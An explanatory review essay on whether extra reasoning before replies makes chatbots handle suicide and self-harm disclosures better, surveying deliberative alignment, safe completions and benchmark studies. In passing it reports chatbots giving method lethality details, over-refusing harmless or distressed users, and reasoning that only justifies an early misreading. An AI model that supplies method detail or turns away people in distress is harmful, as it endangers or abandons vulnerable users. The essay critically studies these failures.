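# Does extra deliberation before sensitive replies make conversational AI safer?

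## What counts as extra deliberation, and what a good reply looks like

Many people bring their distress to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure reported by OpenAI that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in their conversations. A disclosure is a message in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or another crisis. It differs from a request for harmful information, though one message can contain both. One proposal for making chatbots safer is to have them deliberate more before replying to a disclosure. "Deliberate" can mean several things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

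Late on a weeknight, a user might write, "Can you help me text my sister that I'm skipping her birthday? I'm worn out, and people have a better time when I'm not around." The writer may be tired and a little shy. But the message alone doesn't rule out that the last clause is a first, indirect mention of suicidal thoughts, or that the writer has a partner who tells them daily that nobody wants them there.

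A system could pause over this message by reasoning in private, where the model writes several hundred words about what the last clause might mean and the user sees only the reply. It could answer later, after forty seconds instead of two. That wait is the response delay, whatever the system does during it. Or it could show explicit hesitation, meaning words in the reply that mark a pause, such as a question about what the user meant or an admission that it can't tell.

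A person who thinks harder before replying usually also takes longer and looks unsure. In software, these can vary separately. According to *Fast mode*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, customers can run the same model up to 2.5 times faster with no change in its capabilities. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that rate, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take four seconds. A product team could also delay a reply that the model wrote immediately. Reasoning can even come after the reply has started, and OpenAI advises developers who need quick first words to have the model write a short visible preamble and reason more deeply afterwards.

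Explicit hesitation in a reply is also separate from extra reasoning. A model that does no reasoning can still ask about safety if a one-line instruction tells it to, and a model can express doubt at length in its reasoning and then reply with complete assurance. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason with otherwise similar ones on benchmarks that included mathematics problems. The reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of their responses, compared with 4–28% for the others, but users see that uncertainty only if the model includes it in the answer.

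### What reasoning adds to a reply

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This choice usually involves chance, so the same message can get different replies on different runs. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of existing writing, then train it further on examples and judgements of good replies.

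A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes the sequence as a prompt, then a thinking trace, then a final response. If the prompt is *x*, the trace *r* and the answer *a*, a model without reasoning draws its answer from the distribution p(*a* | *x*). With reasoning, it first draws a trace from p(*r* | *x*) and then an answer from p(*a* | *x*, *r*). The trace affects the answer because the model reads it along with the prompt. If the trace over the birthday message includes a line such as "this could be about suicide", the reply is more likely to include a question about safety. If the trace concludes that the user is an introvert, that question becomes less likely. And if the model was already disposed to one kind of reply after reading the message, the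 trace may only elaborate on it.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much of it goes into reasoning. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level, and a single answer may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Developers pay for these tokens but can't read them. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

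### The parts of a good reply

Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal standard yet for how a chatbot must respond to suicide risk. Their scoring guide, VERA-MH, draws on clinical guidelines, earlier research and a public consultation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used a five-part codebook that clinicians had created. The two differ in detail, but together they support a working definition of a good reply as one that acknowledges what the person said, asks directly about safety, matches its urgency to the risk, connects the person with human help, and withholds dangerous detail.

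Under the codebook that Judd and colleagues used, a reply recognises risk only if it names the specific danger; vague language or a helpline number doesn't count. Conveying concern and inviting the person to keep talking are separate items. Users seem to want something similar. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Participants were asked to rank six possible responses to an explicit suicide disclosure. Acknowledging the user and then showing standard crisis resources came first, ahead of showing the resources straight away.

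A good reply asks directly about risk early on, because the rest of the reply depends on the answer. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) put confirming the risk and how immediate it is before any judgement about what should come next. Bentley and colleagues ask for at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts when a message suggests risk. They treat a question phrased to invite a "no" as potentially very harmful, on a par with not asking. They consider it a lesser fault to repeat safety questions when nothing suggests that the risk has risen. Clinical research doesn't support the fear that asking about suicide plants the idea.

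Matching a reply's urgency to the risk requires facts that a first message rarely contains. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a set of 22 criteria for chatbot conversations with adolescents that clinicians refined over 11 rounds, draws on guidance about immediate safety, intent, access to means, recent actions or injuries, and available support. It also covers danger from another person, including abuse, which a checklist about suicide alone would miss. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-tier crisis protocol, a set of written steps for replying to a person at risk. The crisis tier puts immediate safety and crisis resources first, the elevated tier calls for validation and a direct safety check, and the standard tier calls for empathetic engagement without needless escalation. Chatbots have been both too cautious and too permissive. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026)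 collects cases in which they declined to give national suicide statistics or name good online resources, and others in which they directly answered questions about the lethality of methods.

To connect someone with human help, a reply needs to do more than give a phone number. Bentley and colleagues look for replies that name specific crisis resources, encourage the user to contact both professionals and people they know, and give some attention to what keeps them from seeking help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% said they had turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry someone, and 21.3% because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. Participants who recalled an AI suggesting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted a trusted person. Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no detectable link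 with contacting anyone. These findings rely on participants' memories in a single survey, so they can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, but they are a reason to doubt that a referral alone is enough.

Dangerous detail mainly means information about methods. Goel and colleagues limit only the assistance requested, so a model can decline to give instructions and still respond to the distress around the request.

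A good reply to the birthday message might say that the last line stood out, ask directly whether the user has been having thoughts of suicide and whether they are safe where they are, and still offer to help with the text. It might add that the user could tell their sister. It would not open with an emergency number, because nothing yet shows an emergency, but the assistant would be ready to give one after the next message.

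This standard is expert judgement about text. Varadarajan and colleagues note that no clinically grounded evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict outcomes for high-risk users. The people most at risk may also not share the experts' priorities. In their survey, participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year preferred resources or a human handoff to continued engagement by 1.30 rank places, while those with two or more markers of risk preferred them by only 0.07. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last.

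### Three ways to fail

Harmful help is a reply that increases the danger by supplying a method, agreeing that others would be better off without the user, or talking the user out of telling anyone. A missed signal is a reply that doesn't acknowledge the disclosure. In the birthday message example, it would contain only a cheerful, well-worded text to the sister. An evasive reply responds to the signal but avoids engaging with it, for example by giving only a disclaimer or a hotline number.

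Good replies can also contain hotline numbers, so a referral alone doesn't make a reply evasive. Goel and colleagues count a referral or disclaimer as a form of refusal only when it replaces substantive engagement. Evasion overlaps with over-refusal, which means refusing a message that deserved an answer, but a reply can evade without refusing anything. Evasion can also build up over a conversation. Judd and colleagues had 43 practising therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another to an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further talk, which a person in distress could take for dismissal.

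A change that reduces one failure can increase another because the same cue often triggers both. If developers train a model to be more cautious about any mention of death or self-harm, it will give out less dangerous information, but it will probably also turn away more people who only wanted to say how they felt. If they make the model more willing to engage, some of the new replies will be bad.

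Goel and colleagues produced the second effect in an experiment that gave eight models the same social media posts, with or without labels describing the suicide-related content. One judge model, a language model that scores other models' replies, marked refusals, and another checked each reply for 29 kinds of risk, such as inattention and false information. With labels on posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, refusals and other non-engagement by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one risk rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Reducing refusals does not always increase risk, however. The clinicians' protocol, given without labels, significantly lowered risk in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Some of that gain may have come from the protocol prescribing the same behaviour that the judge scored favourably.

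Reasoning can similarly improve one skill while worsening another. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social understanding in persuasion scenarios, compared Qwen-3.5 models with reasoning on and off. In the 35-billion-parameter version, reasoning raised accuracy at reading emotion from 35.75% to 41.25% but lowered accuracy at reading intent from 73.75% to 66.5%. The test covered persuasion, not crisis support, but a reply to the birthday message depends on both skills.

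The choice of measure can hide a trade-off completely. General safety research, including the study by Ri and colleagues, commonly measures how often a model complies with harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. The cheerful text to the sister would pass both tests because the request was harmless and the model granted it.

### The comparison that would answer the question

To test whether deliberation improves replies, a researcher would give the same model the same disclosure and vary only the deliberation, keeping the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the earlier conversation fixed. Replies vary by chance, so each condition would need many samples. The people or models scoring the replies would not know which condition produced each one, and would score harmful help, missed signals and evasion separately.

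Two studies have already used parts of this design. Ri and colleagues drew 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined how models choose between protecting a particular subject and limiting the physical consequences. It ran the same 285 prompts four times at each setting, changing only the reasoning effort. Neither study tested disclosures. Response delay is simpler to isolate, because researchers can show users identical words after different waits. Explicit hesitation is hard to isolate fully, because a clarifying question is both a pause and part of the reply's content.

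Most real comparisons change more than the amount of deliberation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, a practice known as safety routing. The user then gets a different model with different training that also reasons longer, and any of these differences could be the cause if the replies improve.

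Reply length is a less obvious confound. A longer reply has more room to include everything on a scoring guide, and Bentley and colleagues saw in practice ratings that clinicians agreed less about chatbots with longer, more multifaceted replies. Raising the effort setting can also lengthen the visible answer, because the setting applies to all the text a Claude model produces. The size of this effect varies by model, and Anthropic reports that effort barely changes reply length on Claude Fable 5.2. A careful study would therefore measure reply length.

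Added instructions can produce effects that researchers attribute to reasoning, as the clinicians' protocol shows. Even a simple "think carefully before responding" is an instruction as well as a request for more reasoning.

Current products make it harder to compare reasoning with no reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests for no reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5 can't switch it off, so researchers can only compare less reasoning with more on those models. Anthropic says reasoning can be turned off in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. The setting also only roughly indicates how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model decides on each message whether to reason and how much, and tends to reason less as a conversation grows longer. Disclosures often come late in a conversation, so a study needs to record how many reasoning tokens the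 model used when replying to the disclosure.

If the output limit is too low, a model can also use all of it on hidden reasoning and return no reply. This happened at first when Belli and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so they raised the limit to 5,000 tokens. Their evaluation scores only the text of a reply and ignores timers and pop-ups, so it can't measure how waiting affects the user.

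## How models are trained to reason over safety rules

OpenAI's reasoning models reason for longer than its older chat models and also have different safety training. The company trained its first reasoning models, the o-series that began with o1 in 2024, with deliberative alignment. This method teaches a model the text of safety rules and how to apply them in its reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI announced safety routing in 2025, it cited this training and its own tests, in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. The relevance of such tests to a user's sensitive disclosure depends on the rules behind them and on what the testers counted as success.

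*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) traces many safety failures to two limits of earlier training. Models had to answer at once with a fixed amount of computation, however complicated the situation. They also had to infer the developers' standards from large sets of labelled examples instead of learning the standards directly.

### One disclosure, from rule to reply

Suppose a user writes that they have started hurting themselves again and that nobody knows. This message and the safety rule for it are made-up examples, but the steps are OpenAI's.

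Training starts from a model that can already reason and follow requests but has had no safety training. The developers sort prompts into categories and write rules for each. This message would fall under self-harm, and the rules might require the model to withhold information about methods, acknowledge the distress, check for immediate danger and encourage contact with other people.

Next, the developers generate examples. They put the self-harm rules into the system prompt, add the user's message and have the model write a reasoning trace and a reply. Because the rules are in the prompt, the model will often cite them in its trace. It might write that the user is disclosing self-harm and hasn't asked for a method, and that the rules call for support and a question about safety. A judge model that also has the rules scores each example, and the developers discard those with low scores.

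They then delete the rules from the system prompt and train the model on the remaining message *x*, trace *r* and reply *a*, a method called context distillation. The examples were drawn from p(*r*, *a* | *x*, *c*), where *c* is the rules. Training raises p(*r*, *a* | *x*), the probability of the same trace and reply given only the message. After enough examples, the model can write out the relevant rule from memory, and no human has had to write a trace or a reply. A developer could instead supply the full rules with every message, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that long policies slow the reply and that the model may miss the relevant instruction.

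The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts without the rules, a judge that has the rules scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt at the self-harm message might give only a hotline number, while another might acknowledge what the user said and ask whether they are safe tonight. If the rule requires acknowledgement and a question, the second attempt scores higher. If the rule only forbids encouragement and information about methods, both attempts score the same, and training doesn't favour the better one.

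### What the training achieved

In its announcement of the method, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. The main results came from two public benchmarks. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to grant a harmful request. XSTest measures over-refusal, using harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both, and that the training carried over to kinds of safety problem it had not covered.

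That comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 and its rivals differed in many other ways. Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They found that the supervised examples gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refined it. The ablations separate the effects of the two training stages, but they don't show how much of the result comes from reasoning itself rather than from training.

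*R1-ACT* (2025) comes closer to that second comparison. It started from an open reasoning model and added components one by one. Training on plain refusals, with no safety reasoning in the examples, made the model much safer but damaged its performance on reasoning tasks. Adding a structured safety assessment to the examples preserved that performance and kept the model safe, but the model then refused many harmless prompts. Adding just 100 harmless training examples sharply reduced those refusals, so the improvement came from the mix of examples rather than the reasoning format.

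Training a model to refuse without reasoning can make it refuse many harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a method that pairs every refusal with the same reasoning trace, so that the model learns to refuse immediately. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Other researchers have had to reconstruct OpenAI's method because the early work came without usable policies or training data. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm, had the DeepSeek-R1 model reason over them for about 41,000 prompts, and kept the best 1,000 examples. Ri and colleagues later applied this and five other training methods to four open models, which rarely improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal as OpenAI's had. STAR-1 cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8%, but raised its compliance with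 harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%. ThinkSafe had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, cutting harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raising over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. These are mid-sized models facing deliberately hard prompts, so the figures don't refute OpenAI's results for its own systems. They do show that training a model to reason about safety rules can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

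A user, such as someone disclosing self-harm, normally gets one reply, and chance can also decide whether it is safe. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on safety reasoning from stronger models, then generated eight replies to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that a model had failed on a single try, more than half of the eight replies were safe. The unsafe replies still tended to contain reasoning that looked competent, but the model's internal state while producing them stayed closer to that of the original model before this training. The researchers cut successful attacks by about 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks by picking whichever of the eight replies was least like the original model's.

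### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment, as first described, taught a model to decide whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed that this decision could depend on how a request was worded. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for hazardous technical detail but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same detail. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to give safe completions, which are replies that help as far as is safe. It judges the safety of the reply and gives less weight to guesses about the user's intent.

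The supervised stage works as before, except that the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous specifics, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. The larger change is in the reinforcement learning. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a severe violation of the rules to 1 for full compliance. Another, *h*, measures helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is their product:

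*R* = *h* × *s*

A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying well-being and goals. Suppose a user discloses self-harm and also asks about methods. A reply that supplies a method has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A third reply that withholds the method, acknowledges the distress and asks about immediate safety might have *h* = 0.8, for a reward of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they show why the scheme suits disclosures. Training that rewards only correct refusals would not distinguish the second reply from the third. Many disclosures also contain no request, so the model has nothing to grant or refuse.

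Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer where the user's intent was unclear and about as safe elsewhere. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged its reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's more helpful in 30%. Both models reasoned before answering, so the improvement came from a better training target and not from more deliberation.

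OpenAI has since extended this kind of training beyond refusals. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains not covered in training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the refusal and steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. That could suit a user who needs a firm refusal about methods and a warm reply about everything else.

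OpenAI's scheme would still need some changes for people in crisis. Its revised policy on wrongdoing requires the model to disengage with a courteous refusal when a user states a clear intent to cause harm. That makes sense for someone planning an attack, but a stated intent to die is a reason to stay in the conversation. The three kinds of reply also don't include asking a question, which helps only after the user answers.

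### Judgement or justification

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that ordinary refusal training leaves much of what a model knows about safety unused. In its experiments, models trained on examples with explicit reasoning about matters such as user intent and historical context handled unfamiliar attacks better. A reasoning trace can also bring together facts from different points in a conversation, such as a remark about being alone all weekend that seemed unimportant at the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a related measure, in which a separate model writes short notes on earlier warning signs.

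Reasoning also lets a model check a draft. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to sketch an answer, analyse whether it is safe, and only then reply. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), the model considers rules about behaviour, then rules about safety, and then revises the whole. Performance fell when the researchers removed any of these steps. When a user makes a disclosure, such a check could catch a reply that is accurate and kind but includes no question about danger.

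However, a reasoning trace may only justify the model's first interpretation. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning. The classifier scored 0.84 to 0.95 at predicting whether the model would eventually refuse, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model has already misinterpreted "nobody knows" as a remark about privacy, several hundred words of reasoning could repeat the mistake with better arguments.

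A reasoning trace can also give too much weight to an alarming word. Someone who mentions that they stopped self-harming two years ago may want to talk about something else, but a model trained to begin by naming a risk category could treat the message as an emergency. The high over-refusal in *R1-ACT* before harmless examples were added is consistent with this. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* filters out training examples with a related fault, in which the reasoning indicates that an answer is safe but the conclusion labels it unsafe.

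Rules meant for a model's reasoning may also appear in its reply. In a sample training conversation from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks about shoplifting, and the model declines, explains the ethical and legal problems, and suggests saving up. That is a reasonable answer to a would-be thief, but a person who has just admitted to hurting themselves would probably feel reprimanded by a reply with the same structure. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that having models cite extensive safety codes made them less harmful only some of the time and consistently made them less helpful. Simple codes illustrated with cases worked better, which is a reason to teach crisis support through annotated example conversations instead of ever longer policies.

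Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace affects the reply by stopping it partway and sampling several endings. Ri and colleagues measured disagreement among those endings as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refuse. This equals 0 when every ending agrees and 1 when they split evenly. After the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. They also looked for places where the text changed direction, such as from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards an answer, and sampled 100 replies from just before and just after each change. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained such a change, and 71% to 92% of those changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the reply in the direction of the text, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

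An early decision can be reasonable when a prompt is plainly harmful or harmless. Ri and colleagues cite work on ordinary reasoning tasks in which early prediction became much weaker as the questions got harder. An indirect disclosure may be one of the hard cases. Researchers could run the same test there by sampling replies before and after the trace first mentions possible self-harm, and counting how many ask about safety. They could also change one earlier fact in the conversation, such as whether the user is alone, and check whether the trace reflects the change and the reply changes to match. If reasoning helps, the model should miss fewer signals and also raise fewer false alarms. A model that had only become more cautious would miss fewer signals but raise more false alarms.

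### From forbidden requests to people in distress

Most of these results come from benchmarks that test whether a model refuses or answers, which is narrower than testing whether it replies well. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes the instructions for its judge models, which count a refusal as correct and an answer as wrong on benchmarks such as DoNotAnswer and SimpleSafetyTests, and the reverse on XSTest. If a tester classed a self-harm disclosure as a harmful prompt, the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would get full marks.

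*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) includes a system prompt that lists suicide and self-harm, alongside infrastructure attacks and copyright violations, as subjects on which the model must refuse policy-violating requests "briefly and politely". A model following that prompt might well also refuse to help a user who discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* instead includes a template for generating supportive replies to self-harm queries as training data.

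OpenAI's safe-completion tests give credit for more than refusal, but they don't cover self-harm. Illicit activity accounts for 67% of the prompts, and the rest concern hate, sensitive information and sexual content. The scoring would also need to change, because a reply that improves the user's well-being without directly serving the stated task gets a 2 on the four-point helpfulness scale. An excellent reply to the message about skipping a sister's birthday could therefore score a 2.

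In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged the method effective for its purpose but noted that the results concern only "whether the model follows OpenAI's stated content policy". He compared it to telling a person to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. When a user discloses a crisis, the value of slowing down therefore depends on whether the policy describes good crisis support and whether the model recognises that the policy applies to the message. Jailbreak tests check neither, because their prompts are designed to contain a harmful request.

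ChatGPT users may also get less reasoning than the model used in published evaluations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says that some of its evaluations used high reasoning effort, the most a ChatGPT user might get. More reasoning helps least where the right answer depends on context. In OpenAI's *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness*, extra computation failed to stop some attacks on the StrongREJECT benchmark because some of the benchmark's prompts ask for information that the rules allow in certain circumstances.

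These tests apply to crisis support most clearly when a model has to withhold dangerous detail. A person in danger may press for information about suicide methods, or present the request as fiction or research, and a model that resists jailbreaks is probably less likely to provide it. The tests do not measure whether the model would acknowledge the person's distress, ask directly about suicide, or judge how urgently they need help.

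## Experiments that vary how long the same model reasons

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, researchers run the same trained model at several levels of reasoning effort. They have done this often with puzzles and mathematics, sometimes with harmful requests, and very rarely with disclosures.

### The gap on disclosures

The closest match is *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations. It compares each base model's results with elevated reasoning to its results with no reasoning, or with low reasoning if the model has no "none" setting. The baseline excludes providers' default settings, which is sensible because a default may already involve a lot of reasoning. But most models score so highly that a benefit would be hard to see. The mean overall score was 96.4 in the 89 vignettes with imminent risk. Adding a therapeutic system prompt also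 changed some risk scores by about six points, upwards for one combination of model and reasoning setting and downwards for another.

There still seems to be no experiment that varies the same model's reasoning effort on the same disclosures and scores harmful help, missed signals and evasion separately. Recent evaluations came close. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, and each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. One chatbot kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of the simulated user's 10 refusals, and another through 0.01. Every chatbot ran at its default reasoning setting, so the study can't show whether reasoning contributed to that difference.

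Anthropic tests some models both with and without reasoning, but the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report of tests before release, gives only the average of the two conditions for those models. Across both conditions, Anthropic judged 98.8% of Sonnet 5's replies to single messages about suicide and self-harm harmless, but only 63% of its longer conversations appropriate throughout. The second figure rose to 90% with the system prompt from Claude's consumer app, so better instructions can make a large difference without any change to the model's weights.

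A few studies vary reasoning on tasks that overlap with crisis support. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) raised a small OpenAI model's reasoning effort from low to high. The correlation between its estimates and people's symptom scores rose from 0.388 to 0.422, and the average error fell from 9.56 points to 8.23. These results show a modest gain in recognising how unwell someone is, but they don't measure how the model replies.

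In the persuasion test *PerSo*, reasoning raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy at reading emotion from 41.0% to 48.75%. Accuracy at reading beliefs fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points at all three model sizes. The researchers attribute this drop to people's tendency to state beliefs openly, so that reasoning adds complexity where the text is already clear.

*RLVER* (2025) trained supportive chatbots with and without reasoning. The reasoning version was better at identifying the underlying problem and responding to deeper emotions, while the other was better at proposing practical steps. A person in crisis may need both skills within a few minutes. Because the two versions were trained separately, reasoning is only one possible cause of the difference.

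### Harmful and harmless requests

Tests with harmful requests show more clearly how reasoning affects caution. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3, a family of open models, keeping the checkpoint, output budget and numerical precision the same at each size. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion, and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The last increase fell just short of statistical significance.

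The increases were larger, at 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, when the researchers counted unsafe text in either the trace or the answer. A trace adds text in which the model can write something harmful, but harmful text there matters less to a user who sees only the answer.

Results for Claude mostly point the other way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests of four models in default mode and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer. The standard prompts were handwritten and covered seven languages. The harder set had 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts, all generated in English. Harmful intent was harder to detect in this set, and the harmless requests often included elaborate justifications. Each pair of figures below lists default mode first.

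| Model | Unsafe replies, standard prompts | Unsafe replies, harder prompts | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.47% → 0.26% | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.80% → 0.56% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43% → 0.18% | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.74% → 0.93% | 0.95% → 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% → 1.47% | 1.56% → 1.65% | 0.10% → 0.07% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
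| Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% → 1.05% | 0.95% → 1.81% | 0.33% → 0.20% | 7.15% → 4.87% |

On the standard prompts, extended thinking made all four models safer. On the harder prompts, it nearly doubled Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe replies while reducing its refusals of harmless requests. Sonnet 4.5 also refused far fewer harmless requests, but its rate of unsafe replies barely changed.

A measure from signal detection theory, *d′*, helps to separate better judgement from a greater willingness to answer:

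*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests handled safely) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. *d′* rises if a model gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but stays about the same if the model only becomes more willing to answer, because both shares then fall. On the harder prompts, Anthropic's figures give Haiku 4.5 a *d′* of about 3.8 with and without extended thinking, so extended thinking mainly made it more willing to answer. Sonnet 4.5's *d′* rises from about 3.3 to 3.7 with extended thinking, which suggests that it got better at telling the requests apart. The calculation is rough, because a model can handle a harmful request safely without refusing it.

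*SafeChain* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested open models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with an empty reasoning trace, a brief ready-made one, and a long one produced by making the model continue each time it would have stopped. All three methods made replies to harmful prompts safer than the models' usual reasoning did, and the empty trace worked best. If safety depended only on length, shortening and lengthening the reasoning should have had opposite effects. But the methods also changed what the traces contained. A ready-made trace removes the model's own argument for complying, while a forced continuation lets the model revise that argument.

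*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović et al., 2025) reports that R1's accuracy on mathematics rose with longer thoughts up to a point, then fell. It also reports that R1 was more likely to produce harmful content than DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason before answering. The two models differ in training as well as reasoning, so this comparison can't show that longer thought made R1 less safe.

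In studies of adversarial prompts, models have generally become harder to manipulate when they use more computation, though the benefit depends on the task.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have long known that putting a judgement into words can make it worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models versions of tasks on which this happens to people, such as recognising faces and learning categories with exceptions. Verbal reasoning lowered the models' performance on several of these tasks. On other tasks where deliberation harms people, the models did not reliably get worse, perhaps because they don't share human limits such as a small working memory. The largest drop that the researchers highlighted, 36.3 percentage points, came from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so other differences between the two models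 may explain some of it.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which the same model does worse as it reasons for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. In the controlled setup, they requested particular reasoning budgets, such as 0, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens for Claude and open models, and low, medium or high effort for OpenAI's. In the natural setup, they drew five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by reasoning length.

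The controlled setup gives better evidence about cause. In the natural setup, a model that gets confused early may write a longer trace because of its confusion, so the extra length may not have caused the error.

One group of tasks added distractors to very easy questions. A typical prompt told the model it had an apple and an orange, gave a 61% probability that they were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. When the distractors were mathematical, every model was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned longer. In the natural setup, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors.

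In the traces, this happened when models noticed the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details, trying to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 resisted the mathematical distractors better, and with distractors made of computer code, longer reasoning in the controlled setup improved its accuracy. It had more trouble with trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes. Adding distractors to those questions made it more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise and the model stopped applying a memorised solution.

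A second task tested spurious features, which are details that seem informative but predict little. Models estimated students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. The correlation between study time and Claude Opus 4's predictions was 0.43 when it answered without reasoning, but 0.22 with the longest reasoning budget, because the model relied more on sleep and stress. Showing the model eight or sixteen other students with their real grades largely corrected the problem.

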